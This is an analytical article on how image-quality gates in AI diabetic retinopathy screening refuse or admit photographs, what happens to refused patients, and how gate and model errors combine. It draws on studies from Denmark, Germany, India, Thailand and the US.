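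Older patients would bear most of the harm. Including ungradable visits lowered MONA's sensitivity from 90.2% to 87.4% among people under 30, and from 76.2% to 59.1% among those aged 75 and over. EyeArt's sensitivity in the older group fell only from 97.5% to 96.8%.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that products that match human graders on the more serious forms of retinopathy can safely select visits for human grading. All eight products detected those forms with sensitivities of at least 95.8%. But these figures leave out the ungradable visits, so a programme choosing a product should also look at the results for those visits.

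A simple eyesight test might catch some of the visits that the gates miss. Rudnicka and colleagues also tried flagging anyone whose vision was 6/12 or worse, meaning that at 6 metres they can read, at best, what someone with normal sight can read at 12. This raised the share of referable disease that the products caught, and raised the share of all visits flagged from between 23% and 74% to between 35% and 77%. A cataract that blurs a photograph often blurs the patient's sight as well, so the rule should also pick up some ungradable visits, even if the software doesn't detect a problem with the image.

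### Software that refused almost nothing

In a Danish study, the gate rejected no images, but after two specialists in image quality examined the photographs, 68 (18.6%) were classed as ungradable. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a product called RetinaLyze at ten general practices between March 2022 and June 2023. Staff photographed patients without widening their pupils. The software counts red spots on the retina and returns green for none, yellow for a few, and red for several. It rejects an image by returning grey if the quality is too poor.

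That percentage depends on how the researchers handled disagreements. They counted an image as ungradable even if only one of the two specialists rejected it. The specialists disagreed about 10.8% of the images, so both must have rejected only about 8%. The gate still missed nearly 30 images that both had rejected.

Krogh and colleagues compared the software's results with an ophthalmologist's examination of the same patients, once with all the images and once without the ungradable ones.

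| | All images | Without ungradable images |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 336 | 274 |
| Images of eyes with retinopathy | 19 | 15 |
| Retinopathy detected | 14 | 12 |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 73.7% (51.2% to 88.2%) | 80.0% (51.9% to 95.7%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 90.2% (86.5% to 93.0%) | 89.0% (84.3% to 92.3%) |

The apparent improvement in sensitivity is based on only four diseased eyes, of which the software detected two and missed two. The intervals overlap almost completely, so the study cannot show how much a working gate would have helped.

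Krogh and colleagues removed 62 poor images, 58 of which the software had labelled as free of retinopathy. It reported disease in 6% of the poor images and 15% of the others. The numbers are small, but one would expect this difference from software that looks for small red spots. Blur makes the spots harder to see, so such software will tend to report no disease when the photograph is bad.

The staff's behaviour may have made things worse. Krogh and colleagues had trained them to check each image themselves, but had also told them that the software would detect poor ones. The camera showed each new photograph for only two seconds, and staff had to reopen it for a closer look. A few relied on the software and didn't check the images at all. A gate that rarely refuses images can do harm if people trust it and stop checking.

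RetinaLyze has been on sale since 2013 and uses an older type of machine learning, so its gate may not be typical of newer products. But *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (Duggal, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with a different product in northern India. The study first compared three products on 500 eyes, 16 of which a human grader had called ungradable. Two of the products refused none of the 500. Duggal and colleagues describe the gradability rates as excellent, but a rate of 100% means that the product also accepted all 16 ungradable eyes.

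They chose one of those two products because it was the most accurate at detecting retinopathy, and installed it at a community health centre. There its gate rejected 4 of 686 eyes. Human graders judged 50 ungradable, including those 4, so the gate caught 8% of them. It accepted all 21 of the ungradable eyes that had cataracts.

Some of the usual statistics hide this failure. The gate agreed with the graders on 93% of eyes because most eyes were gradable and it accepted nearly everything. Cohen's kappa is more revealing because it corrects for agreement by chance, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Duggal and colleagues report a kappa of 0.69 for image quality, but the value calculated from their counts is only about 0.14.

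Some gates do better. Krogh and colleagues cite a Chinese study in which the software flagged all but 15.8% of the poor images.

### Why refusal rates vary so much

*Barriers and Enablers Influencing the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence for Diabetic Retinopathy* (Tran, Estevez and colleagues, 2025) reviews 18 studies from ten countries. It puts the share of ungradable images at 3% to 24%, though some of the studies it discusses had higher rates. In a Taiwanese hospital, nearly a third of the photographs were not good enough to analyse, although a trained technician had taken them in a dark room.

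IDx-DR's refusal rate has varied widely between sites. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* (Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues, 2026) reports its use on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. It refused 26.1% of patients, and staff could not obtain a full set of photographs from another 10.5%. Only 63.4% received a result, compared with 96.1% in the US trial. The German team did not widen patients' pupils or allow retakes after a refusal, both of which the US trial allowed.

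Pupil size matters because the camera lights and photographs the retina through the pupil. At the German hospital, pupils averaged 4.3 mm wide in patients who received a result, 3.5 mm in those whom the gate refused, and 2.7 mm in those without a full set of photographs. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm received a result. In a US study of EyeArt that Tran and colleagues reviewed, primary care staff obtained usable images from 90% of patients at the first attempt and 97% after using eyedrops to widen the pupils of those who needed it.

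Cataracts and age also raise the refusal rate, and they often occur together. Six of the studies reviewed by Tran and colleagues mention cataracts or other clouding in the eye as an obstacle. At the German hospital, the gate refused about 60% of patients whose records mentioned a cataract obscuring the view of the retina. Patients who received a result were 46 on average, and those it refused were 61. Pupils tend to narrow with age, so an older patient may have a small pupil as well as a cloudy lens. The Danish study excluded people over 70, so ungradable images are probably more common in ordinary practice than it found.

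Failure rates also depend on the equipment and the person using it. At the German hospital, staff failed to obtain a full set of photographs from 40% of the 47 patients examined with one of the two cameras. One nurse failed with 16% of patients and another with 3%. The gate rejected 47% of a medical student's patients on the first day and none on the fourth, but 19% after a break of more than six months. Tran and colleagues also mention dirty lenses and stray light. Most of the studies that looked at the camera model found it made little difference.

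Products also differ in how many views they need. If each photograph had an independent 5% chance of being unreadable, a product that needed four readable photographs would refuse 1 − 0.95⁴ = 18.5% of patients. The real figure would be lower because the chances are not independent, since a cataract spoils every photograph of the same eye. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* reports that missing images prevented analysis for 7.8% of patients with IDx-DR, which needs two images per eye, and 5.7% with RetCAD, which accepts a single image. Failure rates counted per image, per eye and per patient are therefore hard to compare.

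The remaining cause is how strict the gate is. The table compares studies in which software and people judged the same photographs. Its last row covers Silvestrini and colleagues' test of Verily's camera.

| Study | Software | Refused by software | Ungradable according to people | Share of ungradable cases that the gate caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krogh and colleagues | RetinaLyze | 0% | 18.6% | 0% |
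| Duggal and colleagues | Unnamed product | 0.6% | 7.3% | 8% |
| Hunfeld and colleagues | IDx-DR | 29% | 27% (derived) | about 90% (derived) |
| German general practice study reviewed by Tran and colleagues | EyeArt | 36% | 16% | not reported in the review |
| Silvestrini and colleagues | Verily | 14.6% | 6.1% | 95% |

The figures for IDx-DR cover only patients with a full set of photographs. Of all the available images, the gate rejected 5.1% that ophthalmologists could read and accepted 2.8% that they could not. If those percentages apply to patients, about four in five refusals were correct, so the high refusal rate at the German hospital was mostly due to poor photographs, many of which a more lenient gate would have let through.

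A refusal rate reveals little about a gate without this kind of comparison, as two studies of EyeArt version 2.1.0 show. The general practice study in the table had a refusal rate of 36%. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* describes a test in an established Spanish screening programme, also without widening the patients' pupils. Only 4 of the 1,996 images in that test were ungradable, all because of cataracts.

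## What happens to a refused input

A refusal protects a patient only if someone then gets an answer another way. Under the IDx-DR warnings reproduced by Innolitics, if a patient gets no result, the clinic should always either retest them immediately or refer them to an eye specialist. A patient with a negative result can wait until their next test is due.

After a refusal, staff can take another photograph, change the conditions, ask a person to read the photograph, send the patient to a specialist, or take no further action. Leaving a suspicious X-ray out of a research collection does little harm, but a patient whose screening ends after a refusal may have a disease that nobody has looked for.

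### Retakes and eyedrops

The table shows at which attempt participants in the IDx-DR trial got a result.

| Attempt | Pupils | Participants who finished at this attempt | Share of those still waiting for a result who got one (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Natural | 64.7% | 62% |
| 2 | Natural | 8.5% | 22% |
| 3 | Natural | 3.2% | 10% |
| 4 | Widened | 19.7% | 71% |
| 5 | Widened | 3.4% | 43% |
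| 6 | Widened | 0.5% | 11% |

The published percentages add up to 100, so they seem to leave out the 33 patients who never got a result. The last column includes them, on the assumption that they failed all six attempts.

A third attempt under the same conditions worked for only about one in ten of the patients who still needed a result. The fourth attempt, made after eyedrops had widened the pupils, worked for about seven in ten of those remaining, even though their eyes had proved the hardest to photograph. In all, 23.6% of participants needed the drops, and most of them (19.7% of participants) finished on the fourth attempt.

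Ordinary clinics may need pupil-dilating drops more often. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Reliable AI System for DR Screening* (2022) describes 1,052 patients at the Mayo Clinic, where staff used drops whenever IDx-DR could not grade the first photographs. Tran and colleagues report that IDx-DR could grade 580 cases (55%) without drops.

Another option is to give the drops before the first photograph to patients who will probably need them. *Risk factors for nondiagnostic imaging in a real world deployment* (2024) used records from Johns Hopkins Medicine, a US health system, to identify these patients. Giving the drops early avoids failed attempts, but some patients will get drops they don't need, which blur vision for several hours.

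Retakes also give an unsuitable input more chances to pass. Suppose a gate wrongly admits 10% of unreadable photographs, and an operator submits three unreadable photographs of the same eye. If the three tries are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9³ = 27%

If a gate admits 10% of unreadable photographs at each try and the tries are independent, the chance that it admits at least one in six tries is 47%. To keep that chance at 10% over three tries, the gate could admit only about 3.5% of unreadable photographs at each try, and a threshold that strict would also refuse more good ones.

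Repeated tries on the same eye are not independent. If the gate always made the same decision about the same eye, retakes would add no false admissions and the total would stay at 10%. The true total probably lies between 10% and 27%. But some patients fall close to the threshold. In the small repeat study of IDx-DR, one person's photographs passed five times out of ten. At that rate, the person would have about an 88% chance of passing within three tries, even if the photographs that passed were no better than the others.

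### Passing the photograph to a person

A person can often read a photograph that a gate has refused. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examines a system from Google and Verily that had screened about 600,000 patients in southern India. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye and widened the pupils if all the photographs were ungradable. They referred any patient with an eye the system classed as ungradable.

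In a random sample of 4,537 photographs, one per patient, the gate refused 947 (20.9%). US ophthalmologists judged 596 (13.1%) ungradable, so they could read at least 351 (37%) of the refused photographs. A remote reader could have given those patients a result without another trip.

Brant and colleagues explain that the developers made the gate strict so that the main model would receive better images and be more accurate. A hospital could choose a different setting. One with plenty of human readers can use a strict gate, while one with few may prefer to have the main model classify more of the doubtful photographs.

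If a human reader cannot grade a refused photograph either, the patient needs an appointment. These appointments can take up much of a specialist's time. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* covers 13,923 examinations at US clinics for patients with little access to care. Of the 5,709 patients referred, 3,383 (59%) were referred because their photographs were not good enough, and 1,604 (28%) because they had signs of diabetic eye disease.

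The proportion was lower at a clinic in Thunder Bay, Ontario, that used EyeArt, where 13 of 202 patients could not complete the test (Atta, 2026, *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*). Those 13 made up nearly a quarter of the clinic's 55 referrals.

That study also estimated that sending every patient to an ophthalmologist would cost about C$282 per patient. The doctor's fee accounts for C$82, and the other C$200 is the cost to patients and their companions in time, travel and lost income, which doesn't appear in the clinic's budget. The AI test costs about C$57, so a false refusal that leads to a specialist visit costs about five times as much as the test.

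### Google's deployment in Thailand

In an early deployment of Google's eye-screening software, the fallback for a refused image was a long journey. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics. They found a conflict between the image quality the system required and the quality that busy clinics with limited resources could achieve.

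In Thailand, the gate on Google's software for screening eye photographs refused more than a fifth of the images, according to MIT Technology Review's 2020 article *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. The developers had trained the model on high-quality scans and set the gate to reject anything below a certain standard, but nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. The country had about 200 retinal specialists for around 4.5 million patients. Nurses had been sending photographs to a specialist elsewhere, which could take up to ten weeks, and the software was meant to give a result in under ten minutes.

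Patients with refused photographs had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work. Nurses were frustrated, especially when they believed a refused photograph showed no disease. Some spent time retaking or editing the photographs. According to NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, some nurses worried about the travel and expense and discouraged patients from taking part.

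Both reactions weaken the gate. Brightening a dark photograph may get it past a quality check without restoring the detail the main model needs. A nurse who steers patients away from the system spares them a journey but also denies them the chance of a quick result. The clinics could have reduced this pressure by sending refused photographs to the specialists who read photographs before the system was introduced. Some patients would have waited weeks for a result, but fewer would have had to travel.

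Google's team considered training nurses to use their own judgement in borderline cases. That could work when nurses are deciding whether a photograph is sharp enough, but it is riskier for them to overrule the gatekeeper because they see no signs of disease, which blur can hide.

Clinical results from the national programme suggest the nurses' frustration had some basis. Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The programme referred 2,412 of them (31.5%) because of eye disease, ungradable images or poor eyesight. Retina specialists also read every image as a safety measure.

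Tran and colleagues report that the software classed too many images as ungradable. The specialists checked 602 referred images and agreed that 387 (64%) needed referral. A separate panel agreed with 236 of 409 (58%). About four in ten of these referrals may have been unnecessary, but the figures do not separate those made by the gate from those made by the main model.

The clinics' paper records also made it hard to tell whether referred patients saw a specialist. A later Thai project combined AI screening with a digital system for tracking patients (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, *Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy*).

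### Whether referred patients attend

Many patients never go to the appointment. The table gives attendance rates from four studies, mostly for patients in whom the software had found signs of disease.

| Setting | Attended after an AI result | Attended in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in New Orleans | 70% | No comparison group |
| Young people in a US trial, within six months | 64% | 22%, referred without an AI result |
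| Patients at Stanford, within three months | 35.5% | 12%, after human grading |
| Patients in Rwanda | 51.5% | 39.6%, after delayed human grading |

The New Orleans figure comes from *Evaluation of the Efficacy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, in which Galindez, Wang and colleagues studied 225 patients screened with LumineticsCore, the current name of IDx-DR. *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* reports the trial in young people, in which only 25 had a positive result. The review *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* includes the Stanford study, which used IDx-DR. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes the Rwandan trial, which randomly assigned 275 patients to immediate or delayed advice.

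A patient whom the gate refuses may be less likely to attend than one with a positive result. Refused patients are probably more like the comparison group in the youth trial, who also had no finding to act on, and only 22% of that group attended. The comparison is imperfect because a refused patient knows that the test did not work.

The largest US study, *Autonomous AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening at primary care* (Leong, Wolf and colleagues, 2026), includes refused patients. Among 3,745 Johns Hopkins patients, it compared ordinary doctor referrals to eye care with referrals after a positive or non-diagnostic AI result. After adjustment for differences between the groups, patients with an AI referral were more likely to see a specialist. The Ophthalmologist's *AI Boosts Diabetic Eye Care Access* suggests that an immediate result makes the risk feel more real to patients. That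 explanation fits a positive result much better than a message about insufficient image quality. Because the study combines both kinds of AI referral, good attendance after positive results could hide poor attendance after refusals.

It is also uncertain whether faster results improve attendance in places like rural Thailand. Yuan and Lee (2022) discussed the Thai results in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy* and called this benefit "implied but unproven". They added that patients who accept a referral may still find no specialist available.

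Some screening programmes follow up patients with unreadable images as they would patients with disease. *In a Large Healthcare System in the Bronx, Teleretinal Triaging* reports that patients with one healthy eye and one unreadable eye were told to seek care as if they had severe disease, and that a call centre tried up to three times to book them an appointment. *Barriers and Determinants of Referral Adherence in AI-Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* describes a project for older adults in northern India that sent patients with unreadable images to the same district hospital as those with disease. Staff phoned both groups a month later to ask whether they had gone.

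### Why the burden falls on older patients

Older people make more of these extra journeys. In the sample studied by Brant and colleagues, the gate refused 32.5% of photographs from people over 60 and 14.9% of those from younger people. The older group made up 34% of the sample but 53% of the refusals. Cloudy lenses and pupils that don't widen fully are the likely causes, though the study could not confirm this because it had no photographs of the front of the eye.

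A refusal can also take up a caregiver's time. The patients at the Ontario clinic were 71 on average, and more than a third came with a caregiver. A specialist visit may still be worthwhile when the retina is healthy, because the doctor may find a cataract that needs treatment. A more lenient gate would prevent some of these visits, but it could give older patients false reassurance if it accepted eyes clouded by cataracts, as the gate studied by Duggal and colleagues did.

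Race and income may also affect who gets an answer. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *AI-Assisted Diagnostic Tool Shown to Reduce Eye Care Disparities* (2026) reports that African American patients were more likely to receive a referral for an eye examination if an AI tool had screened them. But in the youth trial, those who missed their appointment after a positive result were more often Black or insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people with low incomes. That group was too small for a firm conclusion.

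Age is easier to act on, because a clinic knows it before taking the first photograph. If the Indian sample is typical, a clinic that gave eyedrops in advance to everyone over 60 would give them to about a third of its patients, including about half of those whose photographs the gate now refuses. Patients with dense cataracts would probably still need a specialist, and staff could book that appointment before the patient leaves.

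## How the gate's errors combine with the main model's

A patient gets one answer from the gate and the main model together, so a clinic needs to know how often the pair is wrong. Researchers usually test the two separately. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) notes that most measures treat unfamiliar inputs and ordinary misclassifications as independent problems, and calls for evaluating the whole system. If the separate tests report the right figures, a clinic can calculate the pair's error rate from them.

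### Wrong answers per input

The calculation uses five rates:

- u, the share of inputs that are unsuitable
- m, the gate's false admission rate
- r, the gate's false refusal rate
- e_u, the main model's error rate on unsuitable inputs that the gate admits
- e_s, the main model's error rate on suitable inputs that the gate admits

An unsuitable input produces a wrong answer if the gate admits it and the main model then gets it wrong. A suitable input produces one if the gate admits it, as it should, and the main model makes a mistake. Therefore

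wrong answers per input = u·m·e_u + (1 − u)(1 − r)·e_s

coverage = u·m + (1 − u)(1 − r)

The main model's error rate e_u may be well below 100% on unreadable photographs, because the model gets some of them right by luck. It is 100% on photographs of a disease that the model has no label for.

Suppose 5% of inputs are unsuitable. Suppose also that the gate admits 20% of unsuitable inputs and refuses 5% of suitable ones, and that the main model is wrong on 40% of unsuitable inputs and 8% of suitable ones. The table applies these rates to 1,000 inputs.

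| | No gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable inputs answered | 50 | 10 |
| Wrong answers on them | 20 | 4 |
| Suitable inputs answered | 950 | 902.5 |
| Wrong answers on them | 76 | 72.2 |
| All wrong answers | 96 (9.6%) | 76.2 (7.6%) |
| Coverage | 100% | 91% |

The gate prevents about 20 wrong answers, 16 on unsuitable inputs and 4 on suitable inputs that it refused by mistake. It also withholds about 68 right answers. It makes 87.5 refusals in all, or 4.4 for each wrong answer prevented, so it is worth having only if a wrong answer does more than 4.4 times as much harm as a refusal. This comparison assumes that the inputs the gate refuses are no harder for the main model than admitted inputs of the same kind, which may be false if both models tend to make errors on the same inputs.

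A perfect gate would barely reduce the number of wrong answers, from 76.2 to 76, although it would refuse only 50 inputs. Nearly all the remaining errors are the main model's mistakes on suitable inputs. Halving e_s to 4% would reduce the total to about 40. No improvement to the gate could achieve this without refusing many more suitable inputs.

The gate's value also depends on how many unsuitable inputs arrive. The next table changes u and keeps the other rates the same.

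| Unsuitable inputs | Wrong answers, no gate | Wrong answers, with the gate | Coverage | Refusals per wrong answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 7.6% | 94% | 8.0 |
| 5% | 9.6% | 7.6% | 91% | 4.4 |
| 30% | 17.6% | 7.7% | 73% | 2.8 |

Counting wrong answers per input can make a gate look better than it is, because the rate falls even if the gate refuses inputs at random. Refusing 8.75% of inputs at random would reduce it from 9.6% to 8.8%. Dividing by the number of answers instead would show no improvement, since 9.6% of the remaining answers would still be wrong. The invented gate does lower this second rate, to 8.4% (76.2 wrong out of 912.5 answers).

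In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) call the error rate per answer "selective risk" and the error rate per input "generalized risk". Selective risk is useful to a patient who has just received an answer and wants to know how far to trust it. For comparing whole systems, generalized risk is more suitable because it is the chance that any given input ends in an undetected mistake. The choice can change which method looks best. When they compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, averaging generalized risk over all thresholds ranked the scores substantially differently from the usual measure on five of the datasets.

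In the Danish study of RetinaLyze, e_u was unexpectedly lower than e_s. Counts from Krogh and colleagues imply that the software was wrong on 4 of the 62 ungradable images (6%) and on 32 of the 274 others (12%). A perfect gate would therefore have raised the error rate per answer from 10.7% to 11.7%. The software labelled most of the ungradable images disease-free, which was usually right because only four of those eyes were diseased, but it missed two of the four. When a disease is rare, an overall error rate can hide failures like these, so a clinic needs to calculate the error rate separately for people who have the disease.

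### Several gates in series

Many systems use more than one gate. A file check may come first, then a quality gate, then an out-of-distribution detector, and each one refuses some suitable inputs. If the gates make their mistakes independently, the share of suitable inputs that get through all of them is

(1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)…(1 − r_k)

and the share of unsuitable inputs that get through is m₁·m₂·…·m_k. The table adds copies of the invented gate to the same system, again with 5% of inputs unsuitable.

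| Gates | Coverage | Wrong answers per input | Wrong answers per answer | Extra refusals per extra wrong answer prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 9.6% | 9.6% | – |
| 1 | 91% | 7.6% | 8.4% | 4.4 |
| 2 | 86% | 6.9% | 8.1% | 7.8 |
| 3 | 81% | 6.5% | 8.0% | 10.9 |

Few unsuitable inputs remain after the first gate, so the later gates mostly refuse suitable ones, which the main model classifies correctly 92% of the time. The error rate per answer settles at 8%, the main model's error rate on suitable inputs, while coverage keeps falling by about five percentage points per gate. To keep three gates from refusing more than 5% of suitable inputs in total, a developer would have to set each one to refuse about 1.7%.

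In practice, gates overlap, meaning that they refuse some of the same inputs. Three gates that each wrongly refuse 5% of suitable inputs could together refuse anywhere from 5%, if they always refuse the same ones, to 15%, if they never do. The six tests in Gill and colleagues' chest CT gate together refused 8.6% to 10.8% of its reference images, compared with the 14.1% expected if the tests were independent. Overlap preserves coverage, but gates that overlap on suitable inputs may well overlap on unsuitable ones too, in which case the later gates catch fewer of the unsuitable inputs that earlier gates missed.

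A further gate is most useful if it checks for a different problem. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, tested this on electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. They made suitable recordings unsuitable by imitating realistic mistakes, such as a wrong sampling rate or electrodes plugged into the wrong sockets. Scores from the main model's outputs mostly failed to detect these changes, while scores from a separate model of the training data did much better. The output-based scores still helped predict which recordings the main model would get wrong, because many of its errors were on familiar but difficult cases.

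Bomatter and Gouk therefore combined the two types of check. The check based on the main model's uncertainty is, strictly speaking, abstention, but it reduces coverage as a gate does.

| Recordings | Checks | Coverage | Accuracy of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar only | Unfamiliarity | 98.5% | 80.8% |
| Familiar only | Unfamiliarity and uncertainty | 86.9% | 84.1% |
| Familiar and altered | Unfamiliarity | 49.5% | 80.7% |
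| Familiar and altered | Unfamiliarity and uncertainty | 43.7% | 84.1% |

Accuracy barely changes when altered recordings are added to the test. If they made up about half of the mixture, the coverage figures imply that the unfamiliarity check removed nearly all of them. On familiar recordings, the uncertainty check withheld a further 11.6% of answers. The published coverage and accuracy imply that about 44% of those answers would have been wrong, compared with 19% of all the answers that reached the check. The check was therefore much better than withholding answers at random, but more than half of the answers it withheld were correct.

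### Three ways of counting refusals

For patients who have a disease, the equivalent of the error formula is end-to-end sensitivity. It depends on the share of diseased patients the gate admits (a), the main model's sensitivity on those patients (s), and what the researchers do with the diseased patients the gate rejects.

| Treatment of refused patients | End-to-end sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Left out of the calculation | s |
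| Counted as missed | a·s |
| Referred to a specialist, and seen with probability f | a·s + (1 − a)·f |

The referral formula assumes that the specialist finds the disease in everyone who attends. It is a weighted average of s and f, so refusals raise the system's sensitivity above s only if f is higher than s. If the main model detects 90% of cases, more than 90% of refused patients would have to attend, and none of the attendance studies described earlier found a rate that high. The formula also favors the main model because it counts a positive result as a success, even though those patients also have to attend an appointment.

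Specificity also depends on how refused patients are counted. If the gate admits a share b of healthy patients and the main model clears a share t of those, specificity is t when refused patients are left out. It is b·t when they are referred, because healthy people with unreadable photographs then make unnecessary visits. Reporting specificity alongside sensitivity shows whether a gate achieves high sensitivity by refusing too many patients. Under the referral rule, a gate that refused everyone would have perfect sensitivity, provided everyone attended, but zero specificity.

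All three rules appear in published research. *Real-world evaluation of smartphone-based artificial intelligence to screen for diabetic retinopathy*, a study in Dominica, excluded patients if a human grader had found both of their eyes ungradable. The software graded every image, whatever its quality. In Australia, *Real-world artificial intelligence-based opportunistic screening for diabetic retinopathy* counted a patient as positive if the software could not grade one or both eyes. The researchers chose this rule in advance because, under Australian guidelines, anyone whose retina cannot be seen during screening should be referred.

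Counting refusals as positives can make bad photographs look like an advantage. *Diagnostic test accuracy of diabetic retinopathy screening by physician graders* tested doctors who read photographs from a handheld camera, taken with and without eyedrops to widen the pupils. It counted ungradable eyes as positive.

| | Sensitivity, natural pupils | Sensitivity, widened pupils | Specificity, natural pupils | Specificity, widened pupils |
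|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 | 82.7% | 79.3% | 70.4% | 89.2% |
| Grader 2 | 78.3% | 78.0% | 76.2% | 91.5% |

Grader 1's measured sensitivity was higher without the drops, probably because more of the diseased eyes were ungradable and so counted as detected. The tradeoff was lower specificity, which fell by almost 19 points.

*Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, a review of bias in such research, recommends reporting positive, negative and inconclusive results separately for people with and without the disease. Readers can then apply whichever rule fits their clinic. For a single summary figure, it recommends the "intention to diagnose" approach, which counts every inconclusive result as a missed case if the patient has the disease and as a false alarm if not. The handheld IDx-DR trial's worst-case sensitivity of 64.5% was calculated on the same principle.

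The approach is also used outside imaging software with a built-in gate. *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound* tested ChatGPT on classifying 300 pelvic masses as malignant or benign. The main analysis counted inconclusive responses as errors, and another analysis excluded them.

*A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* compared ways of handling unreadable scans in 26 studies of CT scans for narrowed heart arteries. Counting unreadable scans as positive significantly lowered specificity, and counting them as negative lowered sensitivity. A statistical model that treated them as missing data gave nearly the same estimates as leaving them out. Such a model may describe the test's performance on readable scans well, but a hospital also has to plan for patients whose scans are unreadable.

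### A German test with no eyedrops

The choice of rule matters most when refusals are common. In *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues tested IDx-DR and RetCAD on 1,716 people with diabetes at a specialised hospital in north-east Germany. Staff took the photographs without widening the patients' pupils. Within a week, an ophthalmologist examined every patient, this time with the pupils widened. This included patients without usable photographs, so the study shows how much disease was present among people who received no result.

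IDx-DR gave a result for 1,145 of 1,716 patients, or 66.7%. Staff could not photograph 98 patients, and another 35 did not have the four pictures that the software needs. The gate rejected 438 of the remaining 1,583.

For more than mild retinopathy, IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 90.2% among patients with a result and 52.7% among all patients. The second figure is a·s, so dividing it by the first gives the share of diseased patients who received a result:

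a = 0.527 / 0.902 = 0.585

Of the 313 patients with the disease, 183 therefore received a result. IDx-DR flagged 165 of them and missed 18. The other 130 got no result, and the three rules give very different sensitivities:

- Left out: 165 / 183 = 90.2%
- Counted as missed: 165 / 313 = 52.7%
- Referred, if every one of the 130 is seen: (165 + 130) / 313 = 94.2%
- Referred, if half of them are seen: (165 + 65) / 313 = 73.5%

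The gap was just as wide for the most serious cases. Of the 134 patients with severe retinopathy, IDx-DR wrongly cleared 2, but 56 received no result, judging by the published percentages. At this hospital, following up patients without a result mattered far more to people with severe disease than the main model's mistakes did.

The same calculation for specificity divides 56.9% (among all patients without the disease) by 83.0% (among those who got a result). It shows that 68.6% of patients without the disease got a result, compared with 58.5% of those with it. A difference this large would arise by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such studies, so the patients without results were not a random sample.

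The RetCAD figures suggest that photography, rather than the gate, caused some of the failures. RetCAD scored everyone who had at least one photograph. Its sensitivity was 70.4% among those people and 60.1% among all patients, so 267 of the 313 diseased patients had a photograph and 46 did not. Subtracting those 46 patients from the IDx-DR totals separates failures of photography from later ones.

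| | No photograph | Incomplete set or refused by the gate | Result from IDx-DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy (313) | 46 (15%) | 84 (27%) | 183 (58%) |
| Mild or no retinopathy (1,403) | 52 (4%) | 389 (28%) | 962 (69%) |

Refusals and incomplete sets were about equally common in the two groups. The whole difference came from patients whom staff could not photograph, nearly half of whom had more than mild retinopathy. Poschkamp and colleagues do not explain this, but patients with the disease were older on average and had had diabetes for much longer, so cataracts and narrow pupils are plausible causes. A study that began with existing photographs would have left out all 98 patients who could not be photographed, and its refusal rate would not have reflected them.

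### A strict gate or a more cautious main model

RetCAD also has a gate, but a more lenient one. It rates image quality from 0 to 100, and below 25 it recommends a referral but still gives a score for retinopathy. That score runs from 0 to 5, and by default anything above 2 counts as more than mild disease. Because the score is continuous, Poschkamp and colleagues could also try two lower cutoffs. They chose 1.02 to maximise the sum of sensitivity and specificity, and picked 0.1 by hand to miss as few serious cases as possible.

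The table assumes that anyone with a positive result or no result is referred to a specialist, and its last column assumes that everyone referred attends. The table also includes an ophthalmologist who read the same photographs.

| Reader | Patients without a result | Diseased patients missed | Patients referred | End-to-end sensitivity (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 571 | 18 | 900 | 94% |
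| RetCAD, cutoff 2 | 98 | 80 | 369 | 75% |
| RetCAD, cutoff 1.02 | 98 | 35 | 564 | 89% |
| RetCAD, cutoff 0.1 | 98 | 15 | 766 | 95% |
| Ophthalmologist | 499 | 42 (derived) | 656 | 87% |

At its normal cutoff, RetCAD referred far fewer people than IDx-DR but missed more than four times as many cases. At its lowest cutoff, it missed about as many cases as IDx-DR and made 134 fewer referrals. For RetCAD's highest and lowest cutoffs, the published percentages work out to 79 and 17 missed patients instead of the 80 and 15 given in the text, but this does not change the comparison.

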